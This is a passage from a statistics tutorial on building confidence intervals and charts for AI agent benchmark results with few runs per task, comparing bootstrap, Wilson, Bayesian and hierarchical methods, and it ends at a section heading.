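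The other reply is that many summaries are not averages. The median, the interquartile mean and the F1 score (which combines the share of an agent's findings that are correct with the share of correct items it found) have no standard error formula as simple as $s/\sqrt{n}$. Researchers without the bootstrap may leave the interval out. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that the Llama 3 report omitted intervals for every metric that was not a simple average.

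Miller already makes an exception for complicated summaries, which allows for this second reply, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both mostly assume plenty of data. When Bowyer and colleagues tested bootstrap intervals for the F1 score in small samples, coverage was consistently too low. The bootstrap can produce an interval for almost any summary, but with few results that interval may be far too narrow.

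### Three runs and five runs

Three runs with different scores have $3^3 = 27$ ordered resamples, and one of them consists of the lowest score three times. That resample has a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than 2.5%, so the 2.5th percentile of the resampled means is the lowest score. By the same reasoning, the 97.5th percentile is the highest score, so the "95% interval" runs from the lowest score to the highest.

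That range has a 75% chance of containing the true median. Each run is equally likely to land above or below the median, and the range misses it only if all three runs land on the same side, which happens with probability $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 25\%$. In a symmetric distribution the mean equals the median, so coverage of the mean is also 75%.

With $n$ runs, the range from the minimum to the maximum score contains the true median with probability $1 - 2^{1-n}$, which is 87.5% for four runs, 93.75% for five and 96.9% for six. A percentile bootstrap interval for the mean cannot extend past this range, because each resampled mean is an average of observed scores. In a symmetric distribution the mean equals the median, so with five runs the interval's coverage cannot exceed 93.75%. Drawing more resamples removes only the noise from random drawing and does not raise this limit.

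Actual coverage is lower still because the factor $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$ makes the interval too narrow, and because the percentile method doesn't allow for estimating the standard deviation from a few runs, as the $t$ formula does with its larger multiplier. For bell-shaped scores, the percentile interval extends about $1.96\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$ standard errors each way, and the $t$ distribution gives its approximate coverage.

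| Runs | Multiplier in the $t$ formula | Multiplier the percentile bootstrap amounts to | Approximate coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 1.60 | 75% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.75 | 85% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 1.86 | 90% |
| 30 | 2.05 | 1.93 | 94% |

The four benchmark runs of the five-task example scored 80%, 40%, 60% and 40%. Their percentile interval is 40% to 70%, half as wide as the $t$ interval of roughly 25% to 85%.

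Hesterberg says people think of the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones, and calls this "backward". With few runs, a bootstrap interval can indicate a difference that doesn't exist. When the Flowers Team compared an algorithm with itself, five runs against five, the bootstrap interval for the difference was 259 to 1,564 points of reward, which excludes the true difference of zero. When they compared two different algorithms, again with five runs each, the bootstrap interval of 795 to 2,692 also excluded zero, but a $t$-test found no significant difference (p = 0.1).

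Skewed and two-peaked distributions are harder still, because the bootstrap cannot draw a score that never occurred. If an agent reaches 0.90 in one run out of five on average, there is a 33% chance that five runs will include no such score. Every resampled mean will then be too low. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program learning to drive a car up a hill. Copies of the program needed about 425 steps on average, but most took about 500 and some only 250. The paper warns that even a dozen runs may be too few to estimate the mean and variance of a distribution like this one.

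### Pooling runs from many tasks

Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless recommend bootstrap intervals for evaluations with three to ten runs. They recommend them for a summary over a whole benchmark, with runs resampled separately within each task, and they tested how well this method works.

They trained one of their game-playing algorithms, DER, 200 times on each of the 26 Atari games and treated the result from all 200 runs as the true value. They then drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs, built a 95% interval from each, and counted how many intervals contained the true value. For the median and interquartile mean over all games, percentile intervals worked well from about ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. For the mean score on a single game, they said 20 to 30 runs or more were needed, and on many games fewer than 95% of the intervals contained the true value even with 30 runs.

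The calculation behind the table above explains most of this difference, at least for means. Averaging over many tasks gives a good estimate of the overall variance, so the larger $t$ multipliers are no longer needed. But the factor $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$ applies within each task and depends only on the number of runs per task, so a thousand tasks with three runs each would still produce an interval 18% too narrow. If the overall mean has a bell-shaped distribution, coverage is about 89% with three runs per task, 92% with five and 94% with ten.

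For a mean, this part of the error is easy to correct by multiplying the interval's width by $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, which widens it by 22% for three runs. Agarwal and colleagues suggest a cruder remedy, using a nominal level higher than 95%. Neither remedy is enough with three runs of a single task, and raising the level has no effect because the interval already runs from the minimum to the maximum.

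### Eight passes out of eight

The bootstrap fails completely when all of a task's pass/fail results are the same. If an agent passes all eight runs, every resample consists of eight passes, and the 95% interval is 100% to 100%. The normal formula gives the same interval because the estimated standard error is zero. Yet an agent with a true pass rate of 90% passes eight times in a row 43% of the time. BCa does not solve the problem either. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) notes that BCa is undefined when all results are equal, and the study's software falls back on the percentile interval.

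Better methods consider which true pass rates could plausibly have produced the data. The Wilson interval contains every rate $p$ for which the observed rate $\hat{p}$ lies within $z = 1.96$ standard errors, with the standard error computed from $p$ instead of from $\hat{p}$:

$$|\hat{p}-p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

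$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}.$$

When every run passes, the lower end simplifies to $n/(n+z^2)$. For eight runs that is 8/11.84, so the interval is 68% to 100%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the pass rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which a result at least as bad would occur 2.5% of the time. For eight passes in eight runs, the lower end solves $p^8 = 0.025$, which gives 63%, and the upper end is 100%. Coverage is at least 95% for every true pass rate, but the interval is usually wider than necessary.

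A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats all pass rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $S$ passes in $n$ runs, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is

$$p \mid \text{data} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\; 1+n-S).$$

The middle 95% of this distribution is a credible interval. Given the prior and the data, it contains the true pass rate with 95% probability. Many people mistakenly read an ordinary confidence interval this way. For eight passes, the credible interval is 66% to 99.7%. It leaves out 100% only because it cuts 2.5% from each end. A 95% interval made from the most probable rates would run from 72% to 100%.

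Here are the four methods applied to the five-task example, with the eight passes added:

| Passes | Percentile bootstrap | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 (tasks 1 and 2) | 100% to 100% | 51% to 100% | 40% to 100% | 48% to 99% |
| 2 of 4 (task 3) | 0% to 100% | 15% to 85% | 7% to 93% | 15% to 85% |
| 1 of 4 (task 4) | 0% to 75% | 5% to 70% | 1% to 81% | 5% to 72% |
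| 0 of 4 (task 5) | 0% to 0% | 0% to 49% | 0% to 60% | 1% to 52% |
| 8 of 8 | 100% to 100% | 68% to 100% | 63% to 100% | 66% to 99.7% |

The bootstrap gives its narrowest intervals where the other methods give wide ones. The Wilson intervals for tasks 1 and 4 overlap, even though one task passed every time and the other only once, so four runs give little information about any single task. All these formulas assume that runs are independent and have the same chance of passing, which is reasonable for repeated runs of one task but not for runs pooled from easy and hard tasks.

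A simple way to fix the bootstrap for pass rates is to add one artificial pass and one artificial failure to the data before resampling. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, this gave acceptable coverage at every sample size and pass rate examined. Eight passes and no failures would become nine passes and one failure, and the percentile interval would be 70% to 100%.

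### Coverage tests from 3 to 100 results

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 100%, and for each rate they simulated 200 data sets each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 results. They built intervals by each method for all 80,000 data sets and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. The bootstrap used 10,000 resamples for each data set.

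The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage at every data set size. The normal formula and the bootstrap fell short, most severely in the smallest data sets. Even with 100 results, the normal formula's 95% intervals had only 92.5% coverage. Both methods also failed on real data from a 2025 mathematics competition with 15 problems, where their intervals for some models had zero width.

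The main test favours the Bayesian method because the simulated pass rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as a prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with true rates clustered near the middle, near the top and near the bottom of the scale. The Bayesian intervals became too wide in small samples, which is a safer error than being too narrow, and the extra width soon disappeared as the sample size grew.

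*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) extended such tests to graded and continuous scores, and included the percentile, BCa and studentized bootstraps and several other variants. With fewer than 100 results, nearly all produced intervals that contained the true value less than 95% of the time. The exception was the smooth bootstrap, which adds a little random noise to each resampled score. Its intervals reached 95% coverage on continuous and graded scores, but became wider than necessary as the sample grew. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 results and recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail data.

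For numeric scores, Arawjo recommends calculating a $t$ interval on the logit scale, $\log\frac{x}{1-x}$, and converting it back, which keeps it between 0 and 1. One version of this gives 0.09 to 0.75 for the five scores. That seems more sensible than any interval in the earlier table, although Arawjo's software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 results.

This advice is compatible with that of Agarwal and colleagues, because ten runs of each of 26 games give 260 scores, while ten runs of one task give only ten. The percentile bootstrap is a reasonable choice for summarizing dozens of fixed tasks with ten or more runs each. For a single task with a handful of runs, a chart should show the individual results, with a Wilson interval if they are passes and failures. For continuous scores from three or four runs, any interval that reflects the uncertainty will be so wide that the individual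 scores are more informative.

### Borrowing strength across tasks

Four runs of a task contain little information, but the agent's results on the other tasks can add some. A hierarchical Bayesian model assumes that the pass rates of the tasks come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the data together. Bowyer and colleagues used a model of this kind for questions that come in groups, and it also suits runs grouped by task:

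$$\theta_t \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(d\,\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\big), \qquad S_t \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(n_t,\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta$ is the overall pass rate, $\theta_t$ is the pass rate of task $t$, and $S_t$ is the number of passes in its $n_t$ runs. The parameter $d$ describes how similar the tasks are. If $\theta$ and $d$ were known, the best estimate for a task would be

$$\frac{d\,\theta+S_t}{d+n_t}.$$

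This is the pass rate the task would have after $d$ additional imaginary runs, a share $\theta$ of which passed. Statisticians call the effect partial pooling. It moves each task's estimate towards the overall rate, and moves it furthest when the task has few runs. In the five-task example, with $\theta$ set to the observed 55%, the result depends heavily on $d$:

| Task | Observed | Estimate with $d = 1$ | Estimate with $d = 10$ |
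|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 100% | 91% | 68% |
| 3 | 50% | 51% | 54% |
| 4 | 25% | 31% | 46% |
| 5 | 0% | 11% | 39% |

The model estimates $d$ from the data, but five tasks give little information about how much tasks differ. The observed results are only about six times as probable with $d = 1$ as with $d = 10$. A prior that strongly favoured similar tasks could outweigh that evidence and give task 5, which the agent never solved, an estimated success rate of nearly 40%.

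In simulations of grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that only the hierarchical model had the right coverage at all sample sizes. The simulated data again came from that same model, which favored it, but its coverage remained close to ideal when they changed the distribution of the overall pass rate.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, supports more elaborate models with several levels, such as runs within tasks and tasks within subject areas. The models can also include the effects of different scaffolds or amounts of reasoning. They work with any amount of data, but Luettgau and colleagues recommend them particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 results. On some benchmarks, a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to solve, which limits how much data researchers can collect.

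*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared Bayesian models with the bootstrap, including a version that resamples whole groups of results. On a benchmark for agents, the Bayesian estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability is an advantage only if the estimates are also accurate, since a strong prior keeps estimates stable even when it is wrong. Some evidence on accuracy comes from a different kind of test, benchmarks of how well models resist malicious prompts. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray report that their hierarchical model reduced the average error on these benchmarks by 4% to 73%.

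The US standards agency NIST concluded that when models from a closely related family fit the data well, they give about the same accuracy estimates as simpler methods and estimate the uncertainty more efficiently. But these models depend on more assumptions. Analysts can check some of those assumptions, and doing so may reveal flaws in the benchmark.

Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge the extra work. An analyst has to choose the form of the model and a prior for every parameter, run a simulation to approximate the posterior, and check that the simulation has converged. They rate these checks as the most demanding part. When there are few runs, repeating the analysis with a second reasonable prior is also worthwhile. If the interval changes noticeably, the chart should show both intervals or state the prior in its caption.

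## What to resample: tasks, runs or both

With several tasks and several runs of each, the bootstrap can resample the runs, the tasks or both. The choice depends on whether you want to know how the score might change in a rerun of the same tasks or how the agent would do on similar tasks. In the five-task example, this choice changes the standard error almost threefold.

### Four ways to resample one table

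The stratified bootstrap keeps the tasks fixed. For each task, it draws four results with replacement from that task's four runs, then averages all 20 results. Tasks 1 and 2 together always contribute eight passes and task 5 contributes none, so only tasks 3 and 4 vary. The resampled means show how much the average might change if the agent attempted the same five tasks four more times each. Agarwal and colleagues chose this method because they wanted to know whether new runs would lead to similar findings.

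The task bootstrap draws five tasks with replacement and keeps the four runs of each chosen task together. One resample might contain task 1 twice, task 4 twice and task 5 once, for a mean of 50%. The resampled means show how much the average might change with five other tasks of the same kind.

The hierarchical bootstrap draws five tasks in the same way, then redraws four runs within each. An analyst could also ignore the structure of the table, pool all 20 results and draw 20 from them.

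| What the analyst resamples | Standard error | 95% percentile interval |
|---|---|---|
| Runs within each fixed task (stratified bootstrap) | 6.6 points | 45% to 70% |
| All 20 results from one pool | 11.1 points | 35% to 75% |
| Tasks, with their runs (task bootstrap) | 17.9 points | 20% to 90% |
| Tasks, then runs (hierarchical bootstrap) | 19.1 points | 20% to 90% |

The last two intervals are the same only because the resampled means move in steps of 5 points.

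Pooling gives the wrong interval for both questions. For a rerun of the same tasks, the interval is too wide because the mix of easy and hard tasks changes between resamples, while in a rerun it stays fixed. For similar tasks, the interval is too narrow because pooling treats 20 results from five tasks as if they came from 20 tasks. More runs make the interval for similar tasks even less accurate. With 400 runs of each task and the same pass rates, the pooled standard error would be 1.1 points, although the evidence would still come from only five tasks. Miller therefore calls the pooled standard error inconsistent, meaning it can stay wrong however much data there is.

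Five tasks are too few even for the task bootstrap. Its standard error is too small by the factor $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$ from the previous section, where $n$ is now the number of tasks. The corrected value is 20.0 points, and the $t$ interval covers the whole scale from 0% to 100%, so we can infer almost nothing from these five tasks about how the agent would do on similar ones.

### Splitting the variance

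A short derivation explains the numbers in the table. From here on, $N$ is the number of tasks, $K$ is the number of runs per task, $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of the true pass rates across tasks, and $\sigma_W^2$ is the average variance between runs of the same task.

Averaging $K$ independent runs divides the run-to-run variance by $K$, so the average result of a randomly chosen task has variance $\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2/K$. The overall mean is the average of $N$ independent tasks, which divides the variance by $N$:

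$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2/K}{N}.$$

If the tasks are fixed, the differences between them no longer cause any uncertainty, and only $\sigma_W^2/(NK)$ remains.

The formula also shows why the task bootstrap doesn't need to redraw the runs. The observed task averages vary both because the tasks differ and because four runs do not average out all the luck. Resampling whole tasks captures both sources of variation, so when the hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the runs, it adds the luck a second time. In the example, the variance is 0.0320 for the task bootstrap and 0.0044 for the stratified bootstrap, and the hierarchical variance is their sum, 0.0364.

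One run per task ($K=1$) is enough for a valid confidence interval for performance on similar tasks, if there are enough tasks, because the variation between task scores already includes the full run-to-run variation.

Resampling tasks, runs or both assumes that errors on different tasks are independent. Resampling cannot reveal a server problem that lowered every score, but spreading the benchmark runs over several days and comparing the daily averages may.

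### Why extra runs stop helping

As $K$ grows, $\sigma_W^2/K$ shrinks towards zero but $\sigma_B^2$ stays the same. In Miller's example, the true pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so the variance between tasks is 1/12 and the average variance within a task is 1/6. Compared with one run per task, two runs reduce the variance of the mean by a third and four runs reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

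Lowering the temperature is not a reliable way to reduce variance. Miller considers true/false questions that a model answers with a single token. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it always gets a question right if it used to do so 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it used to be right 40% of the time. In Miller's example, where the original chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variation within tasks disappears, but the variance between tasks triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as for one run per task at the original temperature, but repeating runs can no longer reduce it. Agents that take many steps don't fit this example exactly, because their runs still differ at temperature 0.

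For the five-task example, the two variances have to come from the data. The average of $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$ over the tasks is 0.0875, and multiplying by $K/(K-1)$ to correct for the small number of runs gives $\sigma_W^2 = 0.117$. The five task averages have a variance of 0.200. Run-to-run variation accounts for $0.117/4 = 0.029$ of this, which leaves $\sigma_B^2 = 0.171$. If these rough estimates were exact, other designs would give the following standard errors for the mean over similar tasks:

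| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 24.0 points |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 20.0 points |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 18.9 points |
| 5 | unlimited | unlimited | 18.5 points |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 15.1 points |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 12.0 points |

Adding 60 runs of the same five tasks would reduce the standard error by about one point, whereas spreading the original 20 runs over 20 tasks would reduce it by eight points.

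The calculation is different when only the benchmark's own tasks matter. The variance is then $\sigma_W^2/(NK)$, which keeps falling as the runs accumulate. Going from 4 to 16 runs of each task would halve the standard error, from 7.6 to 3.8 points. (The 7.6 is the stratified bootstrap's 6.6 after the correction for few runs.)

### Dividing a budget

The variance formula also leads to the rule for the most economical number of runs that Zhou gives. With $c_p$ as the cost of a new task and $c_g$ as the cost of a run, a budget $C$ pays for $N = C/(c_p+Kc_g)$ tasks with $K$ runs each, and the variance of the mean is

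$$\frac{1}{C}\left(\sigma_B^2+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{K}\right)(c_p+Kc_g).$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and only two depend on $K$: $\sigma_B^2c_gK$, which grows with the number of runs, and $\sigma_W^2c_p/K$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, and solving for $K$ gives Zhou's formula. With the example's variances and a task that costs ten times as much as a run, the best $K$ is 2.6, which in practice means two or three runs.

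Often the tasks already exist and cost nothing more to use. Then $c_p$ is zero, and the best plan is to run every available task once before repeating any. A team that can afford 200 runs should attempt 200 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks once each rather than 50 tasks four times each, unless it also needs to know how the agent's results vary on individual tasks.

Such a team may only want to estimate the score on the full 500 tasks. This is an intermediate case, because the tasks are a sample but the benchmark they come from is fixed. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, built a mixed benchmark from parts of existing ones, including 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 80 of the 230 in a version of Terminal-Bench. To test whether agents improve when they can work for longer, they resampled tasks and multiplied the bootstrap standard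 error by a finite population correction:

$$\sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{all}}-N}{N_{\text{all}}-1}},$$

where $N_{\text{all}}$ is the number of tasks in the full benchmark. The factor is 0.95 for 50 tasks out of 500 and 0.81 for 80 out of 230.

If a team runs every task, the correction factor is zero, and so is the corrected standard error. A standard error of zero is wrong, because a rerun could still give a different score. The correction should apply only to the part of the variance that comes from choosing tasks. Applying it to all the variance causes a negligible error for the sample that Li and colleagues analyse in most detail, 189 search tasks out of 1,909, but the error matters for a team that runs most of a benchmark once.

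### A simulation of five strategies

The job-search company Indeed tested several ways of resampling in a 2026 simulation. Its model sorted inputs, which are equivalent to tasks here, into four categories and was right 70% of the time. For each combination of 100, 200 or 400 inputs and one to five runs, the company simulated 2,000 evaluations, built a 95% interval from each with 5,000 resamples, and counted how many intervals contained 70%.

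Besides the task and hierarchical bootstraps, it tried three other strategies. One used a single run per input. Another collected several runs but kept only one, chosen at random, each time it drew an input. The last took a majority vote over the runs of each input and bootstrapped the votes. These are the results for 200 inputs:

| Strategy | Runs per input | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
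| Single run | 1 | 96.0% | 12.7 points |
| One random run of each drawn input | 5 | 100.0% | 12.7 points |
| Task bootstrap | 5 | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | 5 | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Majority vote | 5 | 0.0% | 8.9 points |

Across all the settings, coverage stayed between 94.8% and 95.8% for the task bootstrap and between 98.7% and 99.3% for the hierarchical bootstrap. Each figure has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The hierarchical bootstrap's 95% intervals are a third wider than necessary, so they will hide real differences. An analyst who wants 99% coverage can use a 99% interval instead.

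Keeping only one random run of each drawn input fails for a related reason. It produces an interval as wide as a single-run evaluation's, but the reported score averages five runs.

The majority vote measured a different quantity. If a model is right 70% of the time on every input and there are only two possible answers, the majority of three runs is right with probability

$$3(0.7)^2(0.3)+(0.7)^3 = 78.4\%.$$

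The intervals were centred on the accuracy of the vote, so they missed the accuracy of a single run. Voting can also lower a score. On task 4 of the five-task example, where the pass rate is 25%, a majority vote of three runs would pass only 16% of the time. If a product takes a vote among several runs, the accuracy of the vote is the right thing to measure. Otherwise the analyst should average the runs.

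For average accuracy, the company also tried the ordinary standard error formula, which divides the standard deviation of the input averages by $\sqrt{N}$. With 200 inputs and five runs, coverage was 94.7% and the interval was again 5.9 points wide. This supports Miller's view that simple averages do not need a bootstrap, as long as the formula uses one average per input.

The simulation differs from most agent evaluations in two ways. It had at least 100 inputs, and repeated runs of the same input had almost nothing in common. The intraclass correlation measures how similar they are:

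$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2}.$$

It is 1 when every task always passes or always fails, and 0 when all tasks have the same pass rate. It was about 0.025 in the simulation and is 0.59 in the five-task example. The median result that Zhou reports for 99 programming problems corresponds to about 0.75.

The correlation determines how much repetition helps. With $K$ runs instead of one, the width of the interval changes by the factor

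$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}}.$$

For five runs, this is 0.47 in the simulation, which matches the observed value, but 0.89 at a correlation of 0.75. Repeated runs of an agent probably won't halve the intervals, although they did in this simulation.

The correlation also determines how much the hierarchical bootstrap overstates the uncertainty. Redrawing the runs adds $(K-1)/K$ times the run-to-run part of the variance. With five runs, this widens the interval by 31% at a correlation of 0.025, as in the simulation, but by only about 2% at 0.75. The two methods will therefore give nearly the same interval on many agent benchmarks, but the task bootstrap is the better default because it is simpler and never counts the same variation twice.

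Correlations can differ greatly between models even on the same questions. In one study, Indeed ran five small models five times each on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and estimated $\rho$ for the difference the instruction made. It was 0.89 for Gemma 3 12B, where five runs narrowed the interval by only 3%, and 0.02 for Qwen 3 8B, where five runs narrowed it by more than half. Indeed suggests starting with three or five runs, or with a small pilot, and using the estimated correlation to decide whether more runs are worthwhile.

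The simulation provides little evidence about benchmarks with only 10 or 20 tasks. Earlier work by Field and Welsh used far fewer groups and found that the task bootstrap consistently underestimated the variance.

### Related tasks

The task bootstrap assumes that tasks are independent draws, but benchmark tasks often come in families, such as several tasks from the same software project or about the same document. An agent that misunderstands the project or document may fail all of them, so ten related tasks can provide much less information than ten unrelated ones. The remedy is to draw whole families with replacement, keeping all the tasks and runs of each family together.

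For a mean, a formula does the same job. With $\bar{x}_i$ as the average result of task $i$ and $\bar{x}$ as the overall mean, the clustered standard error that Miller recommends is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{families}}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{family}}(\bar{x}_i-\bar{x})\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds up how far the scores on a family's tasks lie above or below the mean. These differences partly cancel out if the tasks are unrelated, but they accumulate and increase the standard error if the scores tend to be high or low together.

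Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on results from Anthropic models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in several languages, but only 1.1 on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage.

The questions within a single long task can also form a family. In LongDS-Bench, later answers in a data analysis task depend on earlier ones. When Xu and colleagues computed accuracy by question type, they resampled the 68 tasks and kept each task's questions together. Treating all 2,225 questions as independent would have greatly overstated the amount of evidence.

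Their sports category has only three tasks, and the interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 0.0% to 64.3%. With so few tasks to resample, the percentile interval runs from the lowest result to the highest, as it does with three runs. Plotting the three results as dots would be more informative.

Whether to resample families also depends on the question. A company that uses agents on its own four software projects can keep those projects fixed and resample the tasks within them. A researcher who wants to know how agents would do on unfamiliar projects should resample the projects. METR resamples families, then tasks, then runs when it estimates agents' time horizons.

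### What published intervals leave out

*DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find the causes of 120 real bugs in 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. The main score is the share of the faulty blocks of code that an agent finds. Each agent attempted every bug three times. The researchers averaged the three scores for each bug, then resampled the bugs 10,000 times. GPT-5.4 had a mean score of 66.6%, with a 95% interval of 59.7% to 73.4%.

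Bugs in the same system may be related, and this agent's scores ranged from 40.0% on HBase to 81.7% on Kubernetes. Jiang and colleagues therefore recomputed the mean 11 times, leaving out a different system each time, and it never changed by more than 2.1 points. This check shows that no single system dominates the result, but it doesn't provide a confidence interval that accounts for related bugs.

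Applied to the published averages for each system, Miller's formula gives a standard error of 3.6 points, compared with 3.5 when all bugs count as independent, so the relationships between bugs hardly matter here. The small number of systems matters more. With the $t$ multiplier and the small-sample correction for 11 families, the interval becomes roughly 58% to 75%.

Jiang and colleagues state that their intervals measure sensitivity to the choice of bugs, not variation between reruns of the same bug. They report rerun variation separately, as standard deviations within bugs and as a count of "flaky" bugs, whose three scores differ by more than 0.2. Even for one of the leading agents, 19% of the bugs were flaky.

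Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *AgentHPOBench*. Their agents adjust the settings of 30 machine learning experiments, and a score of 0 means no improvement over the starting point while 1 means reaching a published reference result. They did three complete runs with Qwen3-32B, a model they could run on their own machines. The mean was 0.148, with a task bootstrap interval of 0.016 to 0.283 and a standard deviation of 0.059 between runs. Dividing that standard deviation by $\sqrt{3}$ gives a standard error of 0.034 for the same 30 tasks. This is about half the standard error that the interval implies for similar tasks.

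Huai and colleagues ran commercial models only once, because a hosted service can change between runs without notice. The interval for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.264 to 0.541, and they warn readers not to interpret it as uncertainty across repeated runs. The warning is right, since one run isn't enough to estimate how much a rerun would differ. But both teams slightly understate what their intervals contain. As the variance formula shows, luck in individual runs adds to the scatter between tasks, which widens these intervals. The intervals don't provide a separate estimate of that luck, and they leave out any change that affects all tasks at once.

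A caption should also mention that AgentHPOBench draws tasks separately within seven research categories, so each category has the same number of tasks in every resample. Huai and colleagues call this "category-stratified", but it differs from the stratified bootstrap of Agarwal and colleagues, which redraws runs and keeps the tasks fixed. AgentHPOBench's method suits readers who care about the same mix of categories. But some categories are very small, and one has only two tasks. The factor $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$ applies within each category, so if scores vary equally in all seven, the intervals are about 12% too narrow.

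Neither benchmark is a random sample of all possible tasks. Jiang and colleagues, for example, generally excluded bugs whose fix changed more than 100 lines, because the cause would have been hard to label. Their interval therefore applies at most to bugs that would have passed the same selection. Indeed recommends treating an interval from a hand-picked test set only as a measure of how much the score depends on the particular items in that set.

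A one-sentence caption can cover most of this. For the five-task example, it could read, "Mean of 5 tasks with 4 runs each; the bar is a 95% bootstrap interval from resampling runs, with the tasks fixed." Resampling tasks instead would make the bar almost three times as long.

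## Plots for pass/fail results and graded levels

A box plot draws a box from the lower quartile to the upper quartile, with a line at the median. It works badly when every result is 0 or 1. In the five-task example the agent passed 11 of 20 runs, so the lower quartile is 0, the median and upper quartile are both 1, and the box fills the whole scale. Almost any pass rate between 25% and 75% gives the same box, with the median line at one end or the other. Above 75% the box collapses to a line at 1, and most plotting software marks every failure as an outlier.

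A violin plot, which draws a smoothed curve of how often each value occurs, is no better for pass/fail results. It has one bulge at 0 and one at 1, and their relative sizes only show the pass rate. The smoothed curve also extends to values such as 0.1 or even −0.1, which no run can have.

### Two agents that both score 50%

For pass/fail results, the informative plot shows how pass rates vary across tasks. Suppose two agents each score 50% on 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 50 tasks and never solves the others, while agent B has a 50% chance on every task. Their pooled passes and failures look identical, but the agents should be used differently. Users can learn which tasks to give agent A. Agent B is worth retrying, at least where someone can recognize a correct result, because a second attempt will succeed on about half of the tasks it failed.

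A histogram of passes per task separates them. With four runs of each task, these are the expected numbers of tasks:

| Passes in four runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Agent B | 6 | 25 | 38 | 25 | 6 |

Real agents fall somewhere between the two. Che, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *GameLogicBench*, tested agents on 72 tasks that involve programming the rules of computer games, and ran three of the agents three times. GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 had exactly the same mean pass rate, 34.7%. The paper also gives the share of tasks that each agent solved at least once and the share it solved every time, which is enough to work out the full histograms:

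| Passes in three runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 11 | 8 | 16 |
| Kimi-K3 | 35 | 10 | 16 | 11 |
| Expected if every task had a 34.7% pass rate | 20 | 32 | 17 | 3 |

The last row is useful to draw behind the bars. Both agents have far more tasks at the two ends than chance alone would produce, so the tasks do differ in difficulty. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 26 tasks and GLM-5.2 on 19, but luck could explain much of that gap.

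With more runs per task, a chart can group the middle bars into a single bar for mixed results. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, gave two models eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. The Gemini model failed every attempt on 6 tasks, had mixed results on 19 and passed no task all eight times. The Opus model failed every attempt on 8 tasks, had mixed results on 11 and passed 6 all eight times. Opus therefore had more tasks it never solved, but it was also the only model that solved any task reliably.

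A similar-looking histogram can show how hard tasks are for a group of models, not how consistent any one model is. *ClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday online tasks, plots the share of eight models that passed each task. The bar at zero contains 68 of its 153 tasks. The axis label should specify whether the chart counts runs or models.

### How few runs distort the histogram

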